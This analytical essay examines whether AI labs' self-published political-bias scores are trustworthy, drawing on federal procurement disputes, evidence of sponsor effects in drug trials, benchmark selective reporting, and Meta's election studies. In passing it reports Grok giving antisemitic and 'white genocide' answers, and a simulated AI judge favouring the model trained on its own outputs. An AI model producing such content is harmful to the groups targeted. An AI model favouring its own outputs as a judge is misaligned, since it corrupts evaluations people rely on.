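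A lab can score well on political bias and still lose federal business over a different issue, as Anthropic did. In early 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk, and by March GSA had removed it from its contract programmes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the dispute to the Pentagon's demand to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes".

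xAI's experience was almost the reverse. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation told the budget office that Grok broke the executive order. It cited answers alleging a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that repeated Holocaust denial. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that antisemitic conspiracy answers would fall under the purchasing restrictions. But Hickok found in March 2026 that the administration had taken no such action and was expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people.

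This may be favouritism, but the rules could also explain it. xAI's federal agreement dates from September 2025, before M-26-04, and agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable. National security systems are exempt, which may cover some of the Pentagon's use. The agreement runs for 18 months, so it should end around March 2027. Any new contract would have to include the bias terms, so how the government handles that contract will be a better test of whether it applies the rules equally.

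### What customers are worth

Labs have a commercial incentive to appear politically unbiased, though its size is hard to measure. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT works as a tool for learning only if people trust it to be objective, and Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. A company with customers in both parties has reason to avoid offending either. A published score may not win many customers, since most people can judge a chatbot by its answers to their own questions. It may matter more to journalists, and to the companies and agencies that have to justify a purchase.

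Federal agencies paid almost nothing for their first contracts. Hickok reports that xAI charged $0.42 per agency and OpenAI $1, so the labs were probably hoping for other benefits, such as regular users and later sales. OpenAI got a new government-wide agreement in 2026, after which the federal personnel office planned to expand its use of AI, Jamison (2026) reports in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*. Jamison adds that more than 70% of the office's staff already used language models. The office had four AI tools, which suggests that it could fairly easily replace a vendor it no longer favoured.

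A lab's score also matters to its business customers. Under M-26-04, agencies must ask for information about a language model even when the model is only part of a larger software product. A company that builds such a product on Claude or ChatGPT therefore needs documents from Anthropic or OpenAI before it can sell to the government. If the lab has no bias results to share, its customer may lose the sale.

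Scandals can hurt a lab whichever way its model leans, but the damage depends on who is offended. The altered historical images came from Google's Gemini, and Google stopped the tool from generating pictures of people in February 2024. The episode still appeared in the executive order 17 months later. Grok's scandals offended different people, and its federal use grew. Two cases cannot establish a rule, especially when the companies differ in so many other ways, but they suggest that a left-wing scandal is currently the more dangerous kind for a lab that wants federal contracts.

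### Which way the incentives push

A lab that sells to the government has a clear reason to publish a low bias score. It could build a fairer model, but it may be cheaper to choose a test on which the current model already does well, or to leave the worst topics out of its summary. The False Claims Act discourages outright lies, but it does much less to discourage choosing a favourable test, because each reported number can be true.

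Labs also have a reason to move their models towards the views of whoever holds power, which at present mostly means moving right. The executive order gives three examples of left-wing bias, so labs have more reason to look for left-leaning answers than for right-leaning ones.

That could make some models fairer. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in most of the models in Hall's survey, so correcting it might bring those models closer to what both parties consider neutral. But a lab would have little reason to stop at neutral, and Anthropic's percentage would not reveal an overcorrection because it does not show which side a model favours.

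Several things limit labs' incentive to please the current administration. Labs sell to people of every political view and in many countries. Control of the government also changes. In November 2026, just before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, Trump issued a directive that lets agencies suspend or ban contractors that fail to comply with it (Wakeman, 2026, *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress*). Labs with federal contracts will soon have to deal with a White House and a Congress controlled by different parties, so a model that pleased only one party would be a poor investment.

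A lab could also give the government a separate version of its model by changing the system prompt. Hickok points out that the public cannot see what "government versions" companies may have provided. A separate version would relieve some of the pressure on the public product, but an agency might then learn little from a published score about the version it was buying.

### What the timing shows about motive

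OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests in October and November 2025, after the executive order and before the budget office explained how vendors could comply. They may have been preparing evidence for federal buyers, but the dates also fit other explanations.

Anthropic says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before the order and while a Democrat was president. Fortune first reported a different timeline and different reasons for the training, and corrected its article the same day. The early start makes it unlikely that the order prompted the training, but it does not explain why Anthropic published a comparison with its rivals in November 2025. The company could have believed in even-handedness for years and still have publicised it because the White House was calling Anthropic biased.

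Anthropic kept publishing bias results in July, September and October 2026, after GSA had removed it from federal contract programmes, so immediate federal sales are unlikely to be its only reason. It might have hoped to win the contracts back, wanted to reassure other customers before the midterm elections, or thought the work was worth doing. The publication dates don't show which of these mattered most, though the company's internal discussions might.

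## How much does sponsorship change results in medical research?

A lab's interest in a good score does not show that the score is wrong. Measuring how much such interests distort results requires many studies of the same product by people with different interests, and there are still too few tests for political bias to do this. Medicine has thousands of suitable studies because drug companies often pay for trials of their own products. Industry funded 68% of 600 heavily cited trials published after 2018, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*.

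Most of the evidence concerns randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a drug or a comparator, such as a rival drug or a placebo (a dummy treatment). A sponsor effect exists if a company's drug tends to do better in trials the company pays for or runs than in other trials.

### The Cochrane review

The standard estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review from Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021). *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a recent guideline for planning trials, still cites the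 review as evidence on industry funding.

Lundh and colleagues reported their results as risk ratios, which compare how often something happens in two groups. The risk ratio for favourable results on efficacy (how well a treatment works) was 1.27, so sponsored studies had such results 27% more often than other studies. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Each interval in the table shows the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

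| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 | – |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | – |

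The team also looked for common faults of method, such as assigning patients to treatments predictably or losing track of those who drop out. Sponsored studies did no worse on these checks and did better on blinding, which means hiding from patients or staff who is getting which treatment. A reader using a standard quality checklist would therefore have trusted the sponsored studies at least as much as the others, and would have missed the difference in their results. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect these "subtle but systematic biases". By the same reasoning, a careful method is not enough to show that a lab's bias test is free of the lab's influence.

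Some of the difference was in the wording, since the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. Readers can avoid that problem by looking at the numbers, but it is harder to tell why the numbers were favourable. The review did not compare the same drugs under different sponsors, so companies may have had more favourable results because their drugs were better.

### Rival drugs that beat each other

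Trials that directly compare two companies' drugs help to separate the sponsor's influence from the drug's merits. Heres and colleagues studied such trials of newer antipsychotics, which treat schizophrenia, in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006). They took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, hid the doses, and replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B". Two doctors who did not know who had paid for each trial then judged which drug the abstract favoured. The doctors chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 cases (90%). The share was similar among the peer-reviewed abstracts, at 19 out of 21.

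When rival companies tested the same two drugs against each other, their trials often reached opposite conclusions, each favouring the company that paid for the trial. A difference in quality between the drugs cannot explain these opposite results.

Two members of the team then read the full reports for choices that might have helped the sponsor. Doses were the clearest example. Some competitors let patients take up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, although going above about 8 mg adds side effects but no benefit. Risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials. Competitors often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg. Short trials also left less time to work for a drug that doctors must introduce slowly.

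Reports seldom said whether a trial had excluded people who had already failed to improve on the older of the two drugs. Including them would put that drug at a disadvantage. Some trials counted a drug as no worse than its rival if it achieved just over 60% of the rival's effect. Several reports described the favourable results in detail and put the unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out.

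Heres and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative, because nobody had repeated the trials without the suspect choices to see whether the results changed. They thought most of the problems were subtle, and they did not accuse the sponsors of setting out to mislead. They also praised the quality of industry trials, many of which were larger and better run than independent ones. They suggested, among other things, that a sponsor ask the rival company to recommend the dose for its own drug.

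### The same drugs under different funders

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) measured the sponsor effect by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. One example is the set of trials comparing Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. All 17 trials were randomised and blinded, and they used the same standard outcomes.

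Three trials are too few to establish much, so Oostrom extended the comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. In trials where the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine was involved, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31% of patients on a placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In trials where the maker was not involved, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of two points. The sponsor effect for paroxetine against a placebo is the difference between those leads, or 14 points.

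Across all the drugs, a drug's average lead over its comparator was 49% larger when its maker was involved. The leads themselves were small, so this does not mean that 49% more patients recovered. The average lead was 0.35 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much results vary), and sponsorship added 0.17. A sponsored drug was still 73% more likely to come first in its trial and 43% more likely to have a statistically significant advantage. When Oostrom gave more weight to trials with more patients, the effect of sponsorship fell to 0.10, about a third of the average lead of 0.30.

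The size of the effect also depended on who had funded the other trials. Sponsorship increased a drug's lead by 39% in comparisons that included trials without a company sponsor, most of which came from government agencies or universities. In comparisons between companies' trials alone, it increased the lead by 83%, probably because each company's interest biased the results toward its own drug. The estimates are imprecise, so the gap between them could be due to chance. If the gap is real, the 39% better indicates how far a sponsor's result is from a disinterested one, and the 83% is a reason not to treat a competitor's test as neutral, including Anthropic's tests of other labs' models.

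Oostrom found a smaller effect for antipsychotics alone, and it was not statistically significant. This result is hard to compare with the 90% that Heres and colleagues found because the two studies measured different things. Doctors in the earlier study judged the overall message of an abstract, which depends partly on its wording and on side effects, while Oostrom used patients' symptom scores. Oostrom also had far less data on antipsychotics than on antidepressants.

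The sponsor effect tended to be larger for drugs that sold more, but the link was weak. Causation could run in either direction. A company has more to gain from a good result when the market is large, but exaggerated results may also increase sales.

### Did the companies simply have better drugs?

A company that spends millions on trials will choose promising drugs, so its results should be better than average even if nobody distorts anything. Oostrom found that companies test more effective drugs and also pick weaker comparators. Both choices can exaggerate the gap between sponsored and independent studies in a simple comparison, possibly including Cochrane's. But they cannot explain why Effexor did better against Prozac in Wyeth's trials than in trials Wyeth didn't sponsor, since the drugs were the same.

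Timing is another possible explanation. A drug might win approval partly through lucky results in its maker's early trials, then do worse when others test it later. When Oostrom looked only at trials published after approval, the sponsorship effect fell by 15%.

Nobody assigned the funding at random, however, so trials with different funders may have differed in unrecorded ways. The trials of Effexor and Prozac covered outpatients in Portugal, inpatients in France and patients in Latin America, among others. Oostrom could adjust for the dose, the length of the trial, and patients' age, sex and initial severity, but had no data on how closely staff monitored patients or how willing patients were to keep taking the drug. If companies did better on these two points, some of the extra benefit in their trials could have been real.

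Kush Dhody, the president of a company that runs clinical trials, cautioned in Drug Discovery News that the results may not apply to other kinds of medicine. Psychiatrists and psychologists rate depression on a subjective scale, which leaves more room for influence than a laboratory measurement does. Assessing political bias also takes judgement, so in this respect it is more like rating depression than measuring cholesterol.

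### Selective publication and trial design

A company can build a favourable record without interfering in any trial. Suppose two drugs are equally good, so each beats the other about half the time. If the company that makes one of them runs several trials and publishes only those in which its own drug does better, every published result will favour the company, even though each paper honestly reports a sound trial.

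Oostrom found signs of selective publication in 77 unpublished trials. Trials of sponsored drugs were more likely to be published when the drug did well, but this link was weak for other drugs. Adding the unpublished trials to the analysis reduced the sponsor effect by 20%.

Many more trials are missing from Oostrom's collection. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23%, or roughly one in four, had results in it. If each known unpublished trial represents four like it, selective publication explains about half of the sponsor effect. If every trial in the collection represents four, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, it explains about 90%. Oostrom concludes that selective publication accounts for most of the effect, but the share depends on assumptions about trials whose results outsiders haven't seen.

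The differences in trial design that Oostrom could observe explained only about 4% of the sponsorship effect. For the same pair of drugs, sponsored trials used similar doses, lasted about as long, and enrolled patients who were about as ill. This weakens the suspicion that doses were the main cause, at least for antidepressants, which made up most of the data. But the margin of error runs from minus 38% to plus 45%, so the observable differences alone could account for nearly half of the effect.

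The design of a single trial can affect its conclusion. In 1996 independent researchers concluded that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later ran a trial and concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. Critics objected that Pfizer had tested it on seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's keenest supporters did not expect it to help. Pfizer's result may have been accurate for those patients, in which case rechecking the data would not have revealed the problem.

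US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files give more direct evidence of selective publication, because a company seeking approval for a drug must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including those it never publishes. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008) describes an analysis of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA judged 38 positive, and 37 of them appeared in journals. About a third of the 74 were never published.

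Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) extended their earlier analysis to 30 trials of four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They found that journal articles agreed with the FDA's verdict on all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones. For vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, both positive trials were published in journals, but none of the five negative ones were. The FDA's files show how different a product can look when every result is available, though they cannot show whether independent researchers are less selective. Outsiders have no comparable record of AI labs' unpublished bias tests.

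### After journals required registration

In July 2005 a group of leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it. A public register makes it harder for a trial to go unpublished without anyone noticing, and researchers often have to state in advance which outcomes they will measure. AI labs could register their tests too.

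Oostrom found that the sponsor effect fell from about 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 in later ones. Among trials registered on the US government's website, the effect was close to zero. That second finding is less certain because only 12% of the trials in the collection were registered there.

Registration may not explain all of the improvement. A 2007 US law required trial results to be reported, and attitudes to openness were changing at the same time. Turner and colleagues also found a partial improvement. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% for the older antidepressants to 47% for the newer ones. Journals exaggerated the benefits of the older drugs by 0.10 standard deviations and those of the newer drugs by 0.05. Registration also does not guarantee publication, since only about a quarter of the registered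 trials that Oostrom examined had reported results.

### Studies that found a smaller effect, or none

Some researchers have compared commercially funded trials only with similar trials of the same treatments, and found a smaller effect of sponsorship. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) combined eight such studies, covering 2,725 trials, in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*. Commercially funded trials exaggerated benefits by about 5% on average, but the uncertainty interval ran from 15% exaggeration to 6% understatement, so there may have been no effect.

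The result was different for trials at high risk of the funder influencing their design, conduct, analysis or reporting. These trials exaggerated benefits by 12%, with an interval from 3% to 21%. This figure is more relevant to first-party evaluation, because a lab that tests its own model controls all of those stages. The same researchers, with many others, also assembled a larger set of 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, reports a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them, in which the estimated exaggeration was 10%.

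These percentages are not directly comparable with Cochrane's 27% or Oostrom's 49%. Cochrane counted how often results were favourable, and a small exaggeration can make many narrowly unfavourable results count as favourable. Larger trials are also more likely to detect a real benefit, so if sponsored trials are larger, they could have favourable results more often without any exaggeration.

*Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain* (Rufato, Prado and colleagues, 2026) examined 430 trials of drugs given after wisdom tooth removal and found no significant link between sponsorship and positive results. Even so, 87% of the sponsored trials had a statistically significant result, compared with 78% of those that reported no industry funding. The sponsored trials had about three times as many patients and more often included a placebo, which is easier to beat than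 a working painkiller. Either difference could explain the gap. The researchers could not classify 42% of the trials because the reports did not mention funding.

Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* that researchers should drop the idea of a funding bias. Cochrane defines bias as a systematic error, and a result that suits the sponsor is not necessarily an error. Choosing a comparator or an outcome is a legitimate decision, regulators have to approve the design, and a publicly funded trial with the same design would probably get the same result. Proving a funding bias would require showing that the same drug does better under the same conditions when its maker pays for the trial.

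The article's test case is ranibizumab, a drug for an eye disease that damages central vision. Patients in two company-funded trials gained an average of 7.2 and 11.3 letters on an eye chart. In a publicly funded trial, the matching groups gained 9.8 and 10.8 letters. The sponsor had not exaggerated the benefit, so sponsorship does not always inflate results. But this is only one drug, and comparing published trials cannot reveal results that a company has withheld. Oostrom's study, which covers many pairs of drugs, comes close to the proof that Roig-Loscertales asks for, and it did find a difference.

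The point about legitimate choices is harder to answer, because a sponsor can choose a question whose true answer is favourable, and the result then contains no error to correct. The result can still mislead readers who take it as answering a different question, as the trial of St John's wort may have done.

A drug company usually wants to show that its product has an effect, whereas a lab that tests its own model for political bias wants to find as little bias as possible. The closest medical parallel is therefore research on harms, where there is little evidence about the effect of sponsorship. The Cochrane review included only four papers on harms, and its confidence interval is compatible with a large sponsor effect in either direction.

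In 2025 López-Moreno and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of red meat and heart disease, and Marion Nestle summarised their findings on the website Food Politics. Of the 15 independent studies, 11 had results unfavourable to meat. None of the 29 studies linked to the meat industry had unfavourable results, but most were neutral and only six were favourable. A neutral result was good enough for the industry, and a small or insensitive study is more likely to produce one. Sponsors who hope to find no effect therefore have less reason to pay for the large, careful trials that drug companies often run.

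## Does the same effect appear in research by technology companies?

Nobody has yet measured a sponsor effect in political bias tests of AI. A researcher could adapt Oostrom's method for drugs and check whether a model leads its rivals by more on its maker's test than on other people's tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 by five points on Anthropic's test, for example, but that lead can't be compared with the result on OpenAI's test because OpenAI published no score for Claude. A bigger lead on the maker's test could also have an innocent cause, since each lab trains its models towards its own idea of fairness.

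The nearest evidence comes from tests of what AI models can do, and from research on politics that social media companies ran or supported.

### Picking the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of about two million of these comparisons. They found that the site let a few companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the scores they liked. These companies could therefore get flattering results even though they do not run the site. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs.

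Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. Each score is an estimate affected by chance, and the highest of several is likely to be an overestimate. For N equally good versions with estimated scores s₁ to s_N, the expected value of max(s₁, …, s_N) is higher than that of any single score.

The researchers tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the gap could easily be chance, but a company free to discard the lower score would still benefit from it. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

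Meta's versions presumably differed, and choosing the best candidate is a normal part of building a model. But publishing the score that decided the choice is misleading, because luck helps determine which version scores highest. A fresh round of votes on the chosen version would remove that advantage.

Singh and colleagues have a stake in this too. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals. They disclose all of this, and anyone with access to the site could repeat the experiment with identical copies.

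A lab that tests its own model for political bias has more freedom than Meta had, because no outside site limits how many versions, system prompts or rubrics it can try. On a test as large as Anthropic's, repeating the same run and reporting the best score would gain it little. With 1,350 prompt pairs and a true pass rate of 95%, chance typically moves the score by no more than about 0.6 points, so the best of ten identical runs would gain less than one point. Trying several system prompts or definitions of bias could raise the score far more.

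A developer can also report a flattering score without meaning to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that computers can search and compare it. It ran the models with many plausible wordings of the instructions and found that most developers had reported scores above the median for those wordings. The developers may simply have reported results from the wording that worked best during development.

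### A mathematics test that OpenAI paid for

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models scored less than 2%. OpenAI had paid the research institute Epoch AI to produce the test. Fortune (2025) reported that mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

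*OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Epoch tested o3 itself the following April and measured about 10%. A sponsor effect is one apparent explanation for the gap, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives others. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, and it may have used an earlier set of 180 problems where Epoch used 290. Each would be a legitimate choice, but a reader who saw only the 25% could not have known how much the score depended on these choices.

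Epoch has also looked for signs that OpenAI's access to the solutions helped its models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in the main set whose solutions OpenAI could see, and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch had held back. In the hardest set, the figures were 25% and 55%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 5 of the 28 hardest problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it could not. These numbers are small, and they predate June 2026, when Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*), but they give no sign that OpenAI trained its models on the answers.

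Epoch could make this check because it had withheld some solutions from the sponsor. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own bias tests, so neither test has prompts that the lab has never seen.

Testers can also receive money from labs indirectly, because some companies that rank AI models sell training data to the labs that build them. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* simulates this arrangement, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the staff of two such companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged both new models on 805 new requests. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that same model only 39% of the time. The customer benefited even though neither judge had leaked any test questions. Human staff might behave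 differently.

### What developers publish and what outsiders publish

Cochrane could compare thousands of sponsored and independent drug trials, but AI research has little data for such a comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these (52%) their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

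A sponsor effect would predict that developers' scores are usually higher than outsiders' scores, but the comparison does not report whether they were. Different settings could explain many of the disagreements, and developers rarely publish their settings. In 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had tested, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' entries included about 17% of them.

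*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers scored each source from 0 (no mention) to 3 (a full account) for the detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. The developers averaged 0.77 and the outsiders 2.64. Part of this gap arose because the researchers searched for outside papers on each subject, whereas a developer's general report scored 0 on every subject it left out. The scores also measure only detail, so they cannot show whose results were more favourable.

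In one of the same study's ten interviews, a commercial developer called bias "something we downplay" in "the current political climate", and said that evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation. Bias here mostly means stereotypes about social groups. The same climate gave labs a reason to publish more about political bias, so what labs choose to report may depend on what their audience wants to hear. One interview is weak evidence for this, but Reuel and colleagues also found that developers' reporting on stereotypes had declined over time.

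Outside checks are uncommon even among developers who let anyone download their models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only 8 of 40 technical reports on such models included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the 40, the developers had copied some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports. Those scores may have come from different test conditions, so a model's lead over a competitor could be due to the conditions.

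Inventors want their inventions to succeed, whoever is paying, so sponsorship is not the only reason people favour their own work. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers whose authors claimed that machine learning solved a class of equations faster than older methods. In 60 of them, the authors under-reported the performance of the older methods. An academic who designs a new bias test may likewise want it to reveal something, so a gap between a lab's result and an academic's does not measure the lab's influence alone.

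### Meta's studies of the 2020 election

Social media research is closer to the subject of political bias, and one project shows in unusual detail how a company can influence research without dictating the results. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began working with outside academics on a series of studies of its platforms and the US election. Meta paid for the project, but the academics took no money from the company. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say.

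The first four papers appeared in 2023. In one experiment, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order Facebook's algorithm chose. Such changes affected what people saw but did not reduce political polarisation. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the academics had enjoyed "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

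Michael Wagner, a journalism professor, spent more than 500 hours as an independent observer of the Meta 2020 US election research partnership. Interviewed in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he called the work trustworthy but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and did not think other companies should copy it.

One of Wagner's reasons was that the academics never held the raw data on individual users, though they could check the code and watch Meta's staff run analyses. Another was that Meta did not let them invent new features to test. Meta also refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal accepted that team's paper, the team learned from a Meta researcher that another group in the project was using similar data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood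 each other. Former employees said that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

Meta's researchers also expected the feed experiments to show small effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. As a result, the first headlines were mostly reassuring for Meta. This order also had a good scientific reason, since experiments were quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. Wagner's evidence is consistent with both explanations for the order.

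Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, then said the papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The journal *Science* objected, and Wagner agreed that some of Clegg's claims went beyond the findings. The Cochrane reviewers had found a similar mismatch between results and conclusions in sponsored drug studies. In Meta's case, however, the academics controlled the papers, and the company added the favourable reading in its own statement. Several of the academics told the Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they asked for and had not tried to influence them.

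A more serious dispute concerned the algorithm used in the feed experiment. The experiment compared the time-ordered feed with Facebook's usual algorithm, but Facebook made 63 emergency changes to that algorithm around the November 2020 election to push down untrustworthy news. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated that the changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, Courthouse News reported. For part of the experiment, then, the algorithm showed users less misinformation than it normally did, which may have made it look less harmful than it normally was.

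The original paper did not mention the changes, although it warned that the results might differ under another ranking system. An editor at *Science* thought no correction was necessary but wanted people citing the paper to know about the problem, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study. The case shows that a company can alter a product while outsiders are studying it, perhaps for a good reason. An AI lab that tightened its system prompt before an election could spoil an outsider's bias test in the same way.

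A result that suits the company can still be correct. In a later paper from the same project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers removed political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout. The study included 25,925 Instagram users and a separate group on Facebook, so it was less likely than a small study to miss such effects.

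Companies may have more influence over which questions researchers ask. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of the papers. These ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users. But the researchers counted past collaboration with company staff as a tie, and some academics may have approached the companies because they already studied users and needed data.

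### Results that did not suit the company

Facebook had earlier commissioned an audit in response to complaints that it was biased against conservatives. Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, led the work with a team from the law firm Covington & Burling. Their 2019 report summarised many complaints from interviews with 133 conservative politicians, organisations and users. The interviews could show that people distrusted Facebook, but the team did not measure whether it treated conservative posts worse than liberal ones, so the audit could neither confirm the alleged bias nor rule it out.

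In 2021, Twitter's researchers and outside academics tested how much its algorithm increased the reach of politicians' posts, using a random group of users whom Twitter had kept on a timeline without algorithmic ranking since 2016. In six of the seven countries they studied, the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Twitter published the result even though it could not explain it. The finding was awkward for the company, but also useful, because American conservatives were accusing it of suppressing them.

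Anthropic also published a comparison in 2025 that placed two competitors above Claude. These cases show that companies sometimes publish results in which they don't win. They are weak evidence of how often companies withhold bad results, because nobody outside knows how many there were. A strong sponsor effect can also exist despite exceptions, as it did in the antipsychotic trials. The ranking also did Anthropic little harm, since the leading scores were so close.

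### How AI tests differ from drug trials

Outsiders can check a lab's bias score more easily than they can repeat a drug trial, which takes patients, doctors and years. They can put the same questions to the public model within days, at a small fraction of the cost. They can also give every model identical prompts, whereas Oostrom had to worry that one company's patients were easier to treat than another's. A lab that publishes its test therefore has to expect that someone will check it, which should discourage it from reporting scores that are false or due to luck.

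Rerunning a test does little to correct a definition of bias that favours the lab, because anyone who reruns Anthropic's test also adopts Anthropic's definition of even-handedness. Rival drug companies at least measure the same thing when they test antidepressants, because psychiatrists have standard scales for depression. Labs have no standard scale for political bias, so their results cannot be pooled as those of the drug trials were.

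Repeating a study exactly is also difficult. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat a study of whether chatbots recommend sponsored flights. Only 2 of the original 23 models were still available to them, and the written description of the method was not enough to reproduce it. Three errors in their own set-up each shifted a result by tens of percentage points without any warning. The models used as graders can also be retired. When *CARE-MH* (2026), a project on mental health chatbots, replaced retired graders with newer models, the scores changed on nearly every measure of one test, although the answers were identical.

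AI also has no equivalent of the trial registers and FDA files that exposed missing drug studies. Reuel and colleagues found no link to a pre-registration for any of the 635 tests in their collection, though the databases they drew on may not record such links. Outsiders seeking an overview must rely on what companies choose to release. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) uses only published scores, and it under-represents organisations that publish no technical reports, however good their models are. If a lab gives no political bias score for a model, an outsider cannot tell whether the lab never ran the test or withheld a result it disliked.

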